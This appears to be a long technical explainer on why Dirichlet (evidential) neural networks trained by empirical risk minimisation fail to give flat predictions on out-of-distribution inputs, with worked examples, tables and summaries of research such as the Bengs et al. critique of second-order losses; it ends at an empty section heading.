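# Why Dirichlet networks trained by empirical risk minimisation do not give flat predictions on unfamiliar inputs

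## What a Dirichlet network predicts and how it is meant to behave

A Dirichlet network is a neural-network classifier that outputs a probability distribution over class probabilities. Given a photograph, an ordinary image classifier returns one vector of class probabilities, such as 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% fox. A Dirichlet network instead returns the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to every possible vector of class probabilities. The more widely this density is spread, the more uncertain the class probabilities are.

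Researchers built Dirichlet networks to distinguish inputs where the classes really overlap from inputs unlike anything in the training data, which a single vector of class probabilities cannot do. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, point out that an unfamiliar input is a reason to collect similar training data, whereas no amount of extra data removes a real overlap. Dirichlet networks include their Prior Networks, the evidential networks that Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) proposed in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, and the Posterior Networks of 2020. In theory, the output on an unfamiliar input is flat, favouring no vector of class probabilities over another. After ordinary training on labelled examples, it is usually much sharper, and researchers disagree about what is missing.

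### Distributions on a simplex

With K classes, a vector of class probabilities is a list of K non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. For three classes, it is a triangle. Each corner represents certainty in one class, the centre represents a probability of one third for each class, and the midpoint of an edge represents an even split between two classes with the third ruled out.

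A first-order prediction is one point of the simplex, and a second-order prediction is a distribution over its points. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, connects this distinction to two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process that generates the data, so even someone who knew the true class probabilities could not be certain of the label. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities. A second-order prediction can represent epistemic uncertainty through its spread, which a single point cannot do.

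The Dirichlet distribution has K positive parameters, α₁ to α_K, known as concentration parameters. Its density at the point p = (p₁, …, p_K) is

Dir(p | α) = [Γ(α₀) / (Γ(α₁) × … × Γ(α_K))] × p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1),

where α₀ is the sum of the concentration parameters and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. The fraction in front only makes the density integrate to 1, so the shape comes from the powers. If every αₖ equals 1, every exponent is 0 and the density is the same everywhere. This is the flat Dirichlet. Parameters above 1 draw the density away from the edges of the simplex, and parameters below 1 push it out towards the edges and corners.

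The predicted probability of class k is the mean of the distribution, αₖ/α₀. The sum α₀ is the precision, and a larger α₀ concentrates the density more tightly around the mean. If m = αₖ/α₀, the variance of pₖ is m(1 − m)/(α₀ + 1). Doubling every concentration parameter therefore leaves the mean unchanged and roughly halves the variance.

### How a network outputs the parameters

Nearly any classifier can output a Dirichlet, because only its last step has to change. A standard network computes K real numbers, the logits, and turns them into probabilities with a softmax. A Dirichlet network instead uses a function that turns the logits into K positive numbers.

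Malinin and Gales use the exponential, αₖ = exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the logit for class k. The mean of the resulting Dirichlet is the softmax output, so one can read any softmax classifier as a Dirichlet network with an unexamined precision. Adding 3.9 to every logit multiplies every αₖ by about 50 but does not change the class probabilities, so ordinary cross-entropy training does not determine the precision.

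Sensoy and colleagues replace the softmax with an activation such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. They call the outputs eₖ the evidence for each class and set αₖ = eₖ + 1, so no concentration parameter can fall below 1, and zero evidence for every class gives the flat Dirichlet. They interpret the outputs using subjective logic, a formalism for degrees of belief. Each class receives a belief of eₖ/α₀, and the remainder, K/α₀, is uncertainty. In their ten-class example, a belief of 0.8 in one class and zero in the others leaves an uncertainty of 0.2. The precision α₀ is therefore 10/0.2 = 50 and the evidence for the favoured class is 0.8 × 50 = 40, so the output is the Dirichlet with parameters (41, 1, …, 1).

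### The three ideal shapes

Malinin and Gales describe what a network should output in three cases. For an input that clearly belongs to one class, the density should be sharp and sit at that class's corner. Where the classes overlap or the data are noisy, the density should be just as sharp but sit at the centre of the simplex, which means the network predicts with confidence that the classes are about equally likely. For an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike those the training distribution produces, the density should be flat over the whole simplex.

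The mean is enough to identify the clear case, but it cannot distinguish a sharp density at the centre from a flat one. Both have a mean that gives every class equal probability. Only their spread differs, and a system that passes on only the mean loses that information.

Small demonstrations show that a network can produce these shapes. In *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of these methods, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) trained an evidential network on petal measurements from the three species in the Iris dataset. For a test point where two species overlap, the density was concentrated between the corners for those two species. For a point far from all the flowers, it was almost uniform, while an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks still favoured two of the species. The demonstration covered only a few hand-picked points in a two-dimensional problem.

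Malinin and Gales ran a similar check with three artificial classes that overlapped heavily. The entropy of the mean prediction was high both in the overlap and far from the data, so it could not distinguish the two regions. A measure of the Dirichlet's spread was low throughout the training region and high outside it. But they trained the network with flat targets on OOD examples, so the result shows that a network can represent the ideal, not whether ordinary training would find it.

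### Where the ideal comes from

The three shapes come from textbook Bayesian statistics. Suppose someone could collect many labels for the same input. Before the first label arrives, the flat Dirichlet describes their state of knowledge. As Ulmer and colleagues explain, if Nₖ of the labels are class k, Bayes' rule gives another Dirichlet with parameters αₖ + Nₖ, so updating only means adding each class's label count to its parameter.

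With three classes and 147 labels, all for the first class, the flat prior Dir(1, 1, 1) becomes Dir(148, 1, 1), which is sharply peaked at a corner. If the 147 labels are split evenly, 49 to each class, the result is Dir(50, 50, 50), which is sharply peaked at the centre. With no labels, it stays at Dir(1, 1, 1). In this picture, evidence is the number of observations, and predictions on unfamiliar inputs are flat without any special rule because the prior is flat.

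A neural network does not count labels in this way. Each training image typically has only one label, and the network must also output parameters for images it was never trained on. The evidence it outputs can at best represent something like the number of relevant labels, and the counting rule does not specify how similar two images must be for the label of one to count for the other.

### Measuring the spread

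To use the spread as a score, one needs it as a single number. Mutual information is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of predictions drawn from the Dirichlet. It is large when the drawn vectors disagree with one another. Differential entropy is the entropy of the Dirichlet density itself. Malinin and Gales derive both in closed form in the appendix to *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*:

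Mutual information = −Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) × [ln(αₖ/α₀) − ψ(αₖ + 1) + ψ(α₀ + 1)]

Differential entropy = Σₖ ln Γ(αₖ) − ln Γ(α₀) − Σₖ (αₖ − 1) × [ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. The simplest score is K/α₀, the uncertainty term of Sensoy and colleagues, which *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) calls vacuity. It equals 1 for the flat Dirichlet and falls towards 0 as evidence grows.

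The two Dirichlets with equal means, Dir(1, 1, 1) and Dir(50, 50, 50), both predict one third per class, so the entropy of the mean is ln 3 for both, or 1.099 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). For Dir(1, 1, 1), the average entropy of a drawn vector is ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833, which leaves a mutual information of 0.265. For Dir(50, 50, 50), the average entropy is 1.092, because nearly every drawn vector is close to one third per class, and the mutual information is about 0.007. The standard deviation of each class probability is 0.24 for the flat Dirichlet and 0.04 for the sharp one.

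| Dirichlet | Intended for | Mean prediction | Entropy of mean | Mutual information | Differential entropy | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (148, 1, 1) | a clear input | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.006 | −8.02 | 0.02 |
| (50, 50, 50) | overlapping classes | one third each | 1.099 | 0.007 | −3.83 | 0.02 |
| (1, 1, 1) | an OOD input | one third each | 1.099 | 0.265 | −0.69 | 1 |

All three measures of spread pick out the flat Dirichlet, but they are not interchangeable. Vacuity depends only on the precision. Differential entropy also rises from the clear input to the overlapping one, so it partly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. It is highest at the flat Dirichlet, whereas mutual information can be higher elsewhere. For example, mutual information is 0.844 for Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1), whose density is concentrated in the corners, because vectors drawn from it tend to put most of their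 probability on a single class, which varies from draw to draw. Networks with exponential outputs can produce such a distribution, unlike those that add 1 to non-negative evidence.

A failure to detect OOD inputs can come from the choice of score as well as from the network. The usual test mixes in-distribution and OOD inputs and reports the AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input above a random in-distribution one; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Malinin and Gales trained a Prior Network on handwritten digits and used characters from another dataset as the OOD inputs. On clean images, every score was almost perfect. They then added strong noise to the training and test inputs, which made the digits hard to tell apart. The AUROC of the mean's entropy fell from 100% to 51.8%, while that of differential entropy fell only to 99.8%. The AUROC of mutual information fell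 from 99.5% to 22.3%, well below chance, so the noisy digits usually received a higher score than the OOD characters.

### Names for the uncertainties

Papers use different terms for the kinds of uncertainty. Malinin and Gales distinguish data (aleatoric) uncertainty, model uncertainty about the network's weights, and "distributional" uncertainty caused by unfamiliar inputs. Ulmer and colleagues use the same three categories. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) has only data and knowledge uncertainty. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, equates aleatoric uncertainty with data uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty with model uncertainty, the part that more data can reduce. Sensoy and colleagues call K/α₀ itself epistemic.

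The simplest consistent usage distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains about the label once the true class probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about those probabilities, and it includes what others call distributional or knowledge uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe this split as a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and the input features. For example, measuring another part of the flower might cleanly separate two iris species that overlap in petal width.

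### From the ideal to training

Most neural networks learn by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which searches for the weights that minimise the average loss over the training examples. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) explains that applying ERM to second-order predictions requires a loss L₂(Q, y) that compares a predicted distribution Q with an observed label y. Training then minimises the average of L₂ over the pairs of inputs and labels, sometimes with a penalty added, and does not use the Bayesian count.

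Ulmer and colleagues therefore call the three shapes idealised and warn that ERM does not reward a Dirichlet network for producing them. Recent measurements suggest that the warning still matters. When Hofman and colleagues compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an evidential network and a Posterior Network were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar kinds of image, while an ensemble of separately trained networks clearly beat the ordinary single classifier. A Dirichlet network can express "no data here", but which part of its training would make it do so in the right places?

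## What minimising average training loss leaves undetermined

The simplest way to train a Dirichlet network is to treat its mean as the class prediction and minimise the cross-entropy. For an input with correct label y, this loss is −ln(α_y/α₀). It depends only on the ratios between the concentration parameters, so minimising it does not determine the precision α₀. The average training loss also has terms only for the training examples, so it does not specify the output for any other input. A different loss can determine the precision on the training inputs and still leave the output on unfamiliar inputs unspecified.

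### Precision drops out of the loss

With exponential outputs, adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the precision by exp(c) but changes neither the class probabilities nor the loss. For example, with three classes, the logits (2, 0, 0) give concentration parameters of (7.39, 1, 1), a precision of 9.39 and a probability of 78.7% for the first class. Adding 5 to every logit changes the parameters to (1096.6, 148.4, 148.4) and the precision to 1393.5, but the first class still has a probability of 78.7%. If it is the correct class, the loss is 0.24 in both cases. However, the standard deviation of the first class's probability falls from 0.13 to 0.01, and the vacuity falls from 0.32 to 0.002.

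The shift can also differ from one input to the next. For any function c(x), adding c(x) to all the logits gives a second network with the same class probabilities everywhere, the same training loss, and a precision multiplied by exp(c(x)). So for any network with high precision on familiar photographs and low precision on unfamiliar ones, there is another with the reverse pattern and the same loss, however much labelled data is used. This is why Malinin and Gales call precision "degenerate under standard cross-entropy training" in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* and train with a different loss.

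Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, formalised the observation in a two-part theorem. First, many Dirichlets have the same mean, so the minimiser of a loss on the mean is never unique. Second, the means a Dirichlet network can produce are exactly the predictions an ordinary classifier can produce, so the extra parameter never improves the fit. The same theorem covers networks that predict counts through a Gamma distribution over a Poisson rate. For these networks, the minimiser determines the second-order distribution, but Jürgens and colleagues still consider the resulting epistemic uncertainty arbitrary, because the Gamma is whichever one makes the predicted counts fit best.

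The same redundancy occurs in multinomial logistic regression, where subtracting one fixed vector from every class's weights changes no prediction. Statisticians usually remove it by setting one class's weights to zero. Jürgens and colleagues point out that doing this in a Dirichlet network would fix the epistemic uncertainty in advance. That class would have a concentration parameter of exp(0) = 1 for every input, so the precision would always be 1 divided by the class's probability.

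They also checked whether the ambiguity shows up in real training runs. Their problem had two classes, one input feature and 1,000 training examples, and a small network output the two parameters of a Beta distribution, which is the Dirichlet for two classes. They trained it 40 times on the same data, for up to 15,000 passes, and changed only the random starting weights. The learned parameters varied widely from run to run, and much less once they added a penalty that favours spread-out distributions. (Averaging the loss over vectors drawn from the Dirichlet, instead of applying it to the mean, does make the loss depend on precision, but it rewards ever sharper distributions.)

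The problem still affects people who want to reuse existing classifiers. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, prove that if the classes are separable and the network can produce any logits, the cross-entropy can approach zero while the precision either stays finite or grows without limit. With exponential outputs, holding the correct logit at 3 and pushing the others towards minus infinity brings the precision to about 20, whereas holding the others at 0 and raising the correct logit forever makes the precision grow without limit. Chun and colleagues therefore train a small extra module, with an evidential loss, that rescales the logits differently for each input, rather than reading a precision off the pretrained logits.

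### What sets the precision instead

Training still produces some precision, and for exponential outputs we can partly work out where it comes from. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of class probabilities minus the label vector, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Both vectors sum to 1, so the gradient sums to zero. When gradient descent changes the weights from one hidden feature to the K logits, those changes therefore also sum to zero.

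Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) show in *Neural Mechanics* that the sum of those weights keeps its random starting value throughout training under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, makes the sum decay exponentially to zero at a rate that does not depend on the data. In VGG-16, an image classifier, the measured sums followed this prediction almost exactly over 100 passes through the Tiny ImageNet photographs. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives such conservation laws as special cases of a more general identity. Adam, the optimiser in the 40 runs above, scales the step for each weight separately, so it need not preserve the sum.

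Without weight decay, the shared part of a Dirichlet network's logits therefore comes from the random starting weights, multiplied by the features the network has learned. With enough weight decay, including on the biases, the logits sum to zero for every input. The product of the concentration parameters is then 1, and the class probabilities alone determine the precision. In the example above, the logits would become (1.33, −0.67, −0.67) and the precision 4.8.

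That value is definite, but it cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If three classes overlap evenly, the logits are (0, 0, 0) and the output is the flat Dirichlet, although it should be sharp. An unfamiliar input with the same mean gets the same output.

### Away from the training inputs

Now suppose that some better loss L did fix the precision at every training input. Empirical risk minimisation would still minimise

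R(w) = (1/N) × Σᵢ L(α(xᵢ; w), yᵢ),

where w stands for the network's weights and the sum runs over the N training examples. If two settings of the weights give the same outputs at x₁, …, x_N and different outputs everywhere else, they have the same R. Collecting more examples from the same source adds terms only where that source produces inputs. Elsewhere, the output depends on how the network extrapolates, which is a matter of its architecture, its starting weights and the optimiser.

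For networks with ReLU activations, one can follow the extrapolation explicitly. Such a network is piecewise affine: it divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Start at the origin and move outwards along a ray x = t·u, where u is a fixed direction and t grows. The ray cannot leave a region and come back, because a convex region would have to contain everything in between. With only finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one for good. From there on, each logit is a straight line in t,

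zₖ(t) = aₖt + bₖ,

and with exponential outputs the precision is the sum of the terms exp(aₖt + bₖ). If any slope aₖ is positive, the precision grows exponentially. If all the slopes are negative, it shrinks to zero. It settles at a finite positive value only if the largest slope is exactly zero.

Let the slopes be (0.3, −0.1, −0.2) and the constants zero. At t = 10 the logits are (3, −1, −2) and the precision is 20.6. At t = 20 the precision is 403.6. Subtracting 0.4 from every slope gives (−0.1, −0.5, −0.6). This shifts every logit by c(x) = −0.4t, so the class probabilities don't change, but the precision is now 0.38 at t = 10 and 0.14 at t = 20. The table also shows the results of passing the same logits through the ReLU outputs of Sensoy and colleagues, αₖ = max(0, zₖ) + 1.

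| Slopes | t | Precision, exponential | First class, exponential | Precision, evidence plus 1 | First class, evidence plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.1, −0.2) | 10 | 20.6 | 97.6% | 6 | 66.7% |
| (0.3, −0.1, −0.2) | 20 | 403.6 | 99.96% | 9 | 77.8% |
| (−0.1, −0.5, −0.6) | 10 | 0.38 | 97.6% | 3 | 33.3% |
| (−0.1, −0.5, −0.6) | 20 | 0.14 | 99.96% | 3 | 33.3% |

With exponential outputs, a precision near zero does not give a flat Dirichlet, even though it suggests a lack of evidence. As the concentration parameters approach 0, the density concentrates in the corners of the simplex, and each corner's share is the mean probability of its class. At t = 20 on the second set of slopes, almost every vector drawn from the Dirichlet gives the first class a probability close to 1. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the mean, which is about 0.004 nats here, whereas the flat Dirichlet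 has a mutual information of 0.265. A far-away input therefore scores as very familiar by mutual information whether the precision becomes very large or approaches zero. Vacuity is 0.007 in the first case and 22 in the second, although the two cases differ only by the arbitrary shift.

Weight decay does not help with this either. If the logits sum to zero for every input, their slopes along a ray also sum to zero, as they do in the first set. Unless all the slopes are zero, at least one is positive, and the precision grows without bound along the ray.

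### What adding 1 to the evidence changes

The evidence-plus-1 form changes both results, but both gaps remain. Shifting all the logits now changes the mean, so the simple invariance no longer holds. But the loss on the mean is still the same for proportional parameters. For example, (8, 2, 2) and (80, 20, 20) have the same mean, and so the same loss, although their total evidence is 9 and 117 respectively.

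The form gives the precision a lower limit but no upper one. No concentration parameter can be less than 1, so the precision is at least 1 divided by the smallest class probability. To give one of three classes 99% and the other two 0.5% each, the network needs a precision of 200 or more. On training data that the network can classify perfectly, pushing the loss towards zero therefore drives the evidence up without limit.

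Far from the data, this form can produce the ideal output. If all the slopes are negative, the evidence falls to zero and the output is exactly flat, as in the last two rows of the table. If even one slope is positive, the evidence keeps growing, though linearly rather than exponentially with ReLU outputs, and the vacuity still goes to zero. Several positive slopes produce a confident split between classes. For example, with slopes of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the mean tends towards 75% and 25% for the first two classes while the precision grows without limit. Nothing in the average training loss makes all K slopes negative in the directions where data are missing.

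### Proofs and tests far from the data

Researchers first studied this kind of extrapolation in ordinary classifiers. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that as an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, the softmax probability of some class tends to 1. The theorem holds in almost every direction for any piecewise affine network, provided that the input space is unbounded and that no two classes have identical slopes within a region, which they regard as a very weak condition. Class probabilities depend only on the differences between the slopes, whereas precision also depends on their level, so the theorem is equally true of both sets of slopes in the table.

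Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to scale each of 10,000 images of random noise before the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds) and 28.1 for the house numbers of SVHN. Most of the scaled images had pixel values above the permitted range. When they forced the values back into it, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

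Bounding the range of pixel values therefore does little to prevent high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. In another test, an optimiser altered noise images by at most 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise the classifier's confidence. All four ordinarily trained networks reached an average confidence of 100% on the altered images, which had no recognisable structure. Using confidence to separate real test images from the altered noise gave an AUROC of 3.5% or less, because the networks were nearly always more confident on the noise.

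Hein and colleagues also show that the behaviour depends on the architecture. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²) centred on the training inputs x_l. Far from all the training inputs, every bump tends to zero, so the logits also tend to zero and the class probabilities become uniform. If the exponentials of these logits were used as Dirichlet concentration parameters, each parameter would tend to 1. The architecture would therefore give a flat Dirichlet far from the training inputs, even though the training loss does not require it.

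*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves a limit on how much a better uncertainty score can help a ReLU classifier detect out-of-distribution inputs. As a single input feature grows without bound, such as a laboratory value far outside the range of earlier patients, the highest softmax probability, the entropy, the variance between several networks and their mutual information all level off at fixed values. The result covers ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off. It requires that every logit keep changing with the feature in the outermost region.

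An uncertainty score that levels off cannot keep rising with distance from the training data, but it may level off at a high value. Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge that sufficiently diverse networks could in principle detect OOD inputs, and one ensemble trained for diversity had smaller regions of constant uncertainty in their plots of a two-dimensional toy dataset. They list Dirichlet networks among the possible remedies. The slopes above show why outputting a Dirichlet is not enough by itself. Its precision need not level off, but it can rise with distance when it should fall.

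### Unfamiliar images that stay in range

Later experiments suggest that networks are not always overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets with inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as blurred photographs or sketches of familiar objects. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions tended to move towards the constant prediction that gives the lowest average training loss. With cross-entropy, that constant is the frequency of each class in the training labels, which is usually a cautious prediction.

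They attribute this to the later layers, which respond mainly to directions that the training inputs occupy. Unfamiliar inputs align less well with these directions, so their features shrink from layer to layer and the biases dominate the output. This is compatible with Hein's theorem, which concerns inputs multiplied by a huge factor. That scaling makes the features grow, whereas a blurred photograph keeps its pixel values in range. Even within that range there are exceptions, such as digits that an optimiser had altered to fool the classifier, which produced larger features and predictions further from the constant. A model that estimated age from faces moved towards the constant under blur but away from it under impulse noise, perhaps because it treated the speckles as wrinkles.

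Kang and colleagues did not test Dirichlet networks, and a drift of the mean would not determine the precision. They note that several constant outputs can minimise the cross-entropy equally well because they represent the same class frequencies. With three equally common classes, the logits (0, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5) are both optimal constants, but the first gives the flat Dirichlet and the second gives parameters of 148.4 each. A loss that does determine the precision gives no reason to expect flatness either, because a large training set determines the class frequencies very accurately.

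Architecture also affects predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, rescales each hidden vector to a fixed size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) studies its effect on inputs far from the training data. A layer norm placed just before the last layer bounds the logits, so the precision cannot grow without limit or shrink to zero, but it can still be high on unfamiliar inputs.

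### Unfamiliar inputs close to the data

Arguments about rays and limits do not cover unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data. The trend that Kang and colleagues found is unfavourable for such inputs, because the smallest shifts move the prediction least. Hein and colleagues tested several inputs of this kind, although their tests are old and measure only softmax confidence. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 99.1% on new digits, 82.1% on handwritten letters and 49.2% on greyscale photographs. Its AUROC for distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from digits was 99.6% for the photographs but only 88.3% for the letters.

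However, visual similarity does not always predict the result. The CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 76.4% on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other kinds of object, but 82.5% on smoothed noise. The AUROC was about 86% for the photographs and 83% for the noise.

Even the RBF network does not guarantee flat predictions close to the training data. Hein and colleagues calculate the distance from the nearest training input beyond which its class probabilities must be nearly uniform. With ten classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ between any two classes by at most 100 in total, every probability is within one percentage point of 10% for inputs more than 2.64 from the nearest training input. At shorter distances, the basis functions centred on nearby training inputs add evidence to the prediction. The average training loss does not determine how far a label's evidence should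 extend to inputs outside the training set.

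## The view that class labels cannot teach a network how uncertain to be

Cross-entropy on the mean prediction does not determine the Dirichlet's precision, so most evidential methods use a loss that depends on the whole distribution. Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman, later joined by Mira Jürgens and Nis Meinert, argue that no loss computed from class labels can teach a network how spread out its second-order prediction should be, because the labels contain no information about this.

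### What labels are samples of

People normally learn a distribution from samples of it. For example, the share of heads in repeated coin tosses is an estimate of the coin's probability of heads. Learning a Dirichlet this way would require a sample of probability vectors drawn from it. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that nobody can collect such a sample, even in principle. If a coin's probability of heads is 0.7, it is 0.7 on every toss, so there is no distribution of probabilities to sample from. A second-order prediction for this coin describes what the learner does not yet know, which changes with more tosses although the coin stays the same.

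Since each photograph usually has only one label, a learner has to pool the labels of similar images, and the labels in each group are then roughly like flips of one coin. Bengs and colleagues prove their results for the coin itself, where the learner has many labels for one unknown probability. A method that gets its uncertainty wrong in this easy case is unlikely to get it right for photographs.

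They conclude that learning how uncertain to be requires a prior, as in the Bayesian label count. Evidential methods try to get the same result by minimising a loss.

### Why labels are enough for first-order predictions

For ordinary class probabilities, minimising a loss does work, although nobody observes the true probabilities there either. The reason is a property of certain losses. Let L₁(q, y) be a loss that compares predicted class probabilities q with an observed label y. If the true probabilities are p, its expected value is

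S₁(q, p) = Σₖ pₖ × L₁(q, k).

The loss is a proper scoring rule if predicting q = p gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if no other prediction does equally well. The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers implicitly rely on expected scores whenever they average a loss over a dataset. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the label vector.

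For the coin with a 70% chance of heads, the expected cross-entropy of a forecast q for heads is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). It equals 0.611 at q = 0.7, 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. With enough tosses, minimising the average loss therefore leads to a forecast of 0.7.

*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) points out that under a scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper, a forecast can reach the lowest expected loss and still differ from the truth.

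Some natural losses are not proper. Suppose a forecaster draws a guess from the forecast and incurs a loss of 1 if it is wrong. The expected loss for the coin is 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain of heads, although 30% of tosses come up tails. Bengs and colleagues use this example because the averaged losses of evidential methods have the same fault at the level of distributions over class probabilities.

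### Why averaging a loss removes the spread

Evidential methods commonly take a proper first-order loss and average it over class-probability vectors drawn from the predicted distribution Q:

L₂(Q, y) = E_{p∼Q}[L₁(p, y)].

Sensoy and colleagues average the Brier score in this way, and Posterior Networks average the cross-entropy. Both first-order losses are convex in p, so Jensen's inequality applies: the loss at the average of several predictions is at most the average of their losses. Writing p̄ for the mean of Q,

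L₁(p̄, y) ≤ E_{p∼Q}[L₁(p, y)].

The left side is the averaged loss of a point mass at p̄, a distribution that puts all its probability on that vector. Replacing any Q with a point mass at its mean therefore never raises the loss, whatever the label. The best choice is a point mass at the vector that minimises the ordinary first-order loss. For a coin, that vector is given by the observed share of heads.

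Cross-entropy averaged over a Dirichlet is ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y), where ψ is the digamma function. Suppose 10 tosses give 7 heads and 3 tails. The table lists the average loss over these tosses for several predictions, with tails as the first class.

| Prediction | Average loss | Standard deviation of the heads probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dir(1, 1), the flat Dirichlet | 1.0000 | 0.29 |
| Dir(4, 8), the Bayesian posterior | 0.6549 | 0.13 |
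| Dir(3, 7) | 0.6640 | 0.14 |
| Dir(30, 70) | 0.6159 | 0.05 |
| Dir(300, 700) | 0.6114 | 0.01 |
| Dir(3c, 7c) as c grows without limit | 0.6109 | 0 |

The loss keeps falling as c grows, so no Dirichlet minimises it, and the Bayesian answer has a higher loss than a sharper distribution with the right mean. If 10,000 tosses give 7,000 heads, the average loss is the same function of the prediction as it is for 7 heads in 10 tosses. A Bayesian would report a standard deviation of 0.13 after 10 tosses and about 0.005 after 10,000, but training on the average loss drives c towards infinity, and so towards complete certainty, in both cases.

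At a fixed mean, greater precision lowers the averaged cross-entropy even when the prediction is wrong. If the label is tails, Dir(2, 8) has a loss of 1.83 and Dir(20, 80) has a loss of 1.63, although both give tails a mean probability of 0.2. So no training example, whether the network classifies it correctly or not, pushes the network to keep its mean and reduce its precision.

Jürgens and colleagues observed the effect in their 40 repeated training runs. With the averaged loss, the two concentration parameters were still growing when training ended.

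Bengs and colleagues show that with a concave loss, which is rare in machine learning, the minimiser moves to a corner, where one class has probability 1. After 7 heads and 3 tails, the learner would be certain that the coin always lands heads, even though the three tails rule this out.

### Two requirements and three theorems

Bengs and colleagues state two minimal requirements for a second-order loss. They apply to the distribution that minimises the total loss over N tosses:

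1. Its expected uncertainty must never rise as N grows, and must fall at some point.
2. As N goes to infinity, it must converge to a point mass at the true probabilities.

Their first theorem is that the averaged loss fails the first requirement if L₁ is convex. The minimiser of this loss is a point mass for every N, so the uncertainty starts at its lowest value and cannot fall. The proof uses only Jensen's inequality, so the theorem holds for any second-order distribution, not just Dirichlets.

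In practice, most evidential methods add a penalty for departing from the flat Dirichlet:

L₂(Q, y) = E_{p∼Q}[L₁(p, y)] + λ × KL(Q ‖ flat).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q departs from the flat Dirichlet, and the regularisation weight λ sets how heavily the loss penalises that departure. Up to a constant, this divergence is minus the differential entropy of Q. The second theorem is that if λ is too large, the minimiser stays spread out however much data there is, so the loss fails the second requirement. The third is that if λ is too small, the minimiser is still a point mass for every N, so the loss fails the first requirement.

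In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) identified an error in the proofs of the second and third theorems. Both proofs set the differential entropy of a point mass to 0. The ordinary entropy of an outcome that is certain is 0, but differential entropy goes to minus infinity as a density narrows to a point. With the correct value, a point mass incurs an infinite penalty for any positive λ and can never be the minimiser, so the third theorem fails.

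Shen and colleagues strengthen the second theorem's conclusion by showing that for every positive λ, not just large ones, the optimum keeps a spread that more data does not remove. For example, with cross-entropy, λ = 1 and unlimited tosses of a fair coin, the optimum is Dir(1.5, 1.5), which has a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.29 for the flat Dirichlet.

The first requirement also fails in this example, although the original proof does not show it. After a single toss, the optimum is Dir(1, 2) or Dir(2, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.24, so the learner is slightly less certain after infinitely many tosses than after one.

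Real networks behave similarly. Shen and colleagues trained several kinds of evidential network on increasing amounts of image data and used mutual information to measure their epistemic uncertainty on held-out test images. Accuracy improved with more data, but the measured uncertainty hardly changed.

Bengs and colleagues argue that one label cannot show whether a given amount of uncertainty is appropriate. A nearly flat prediction is reasonable after two tosses but not after two million, and the loss L₂(Q, y) has no input for how much the learner already knows. They accept that letting λ shrink as N grows would help, but object that whoever chose the schedule for λ would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside.

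### A simulation with a different penalty

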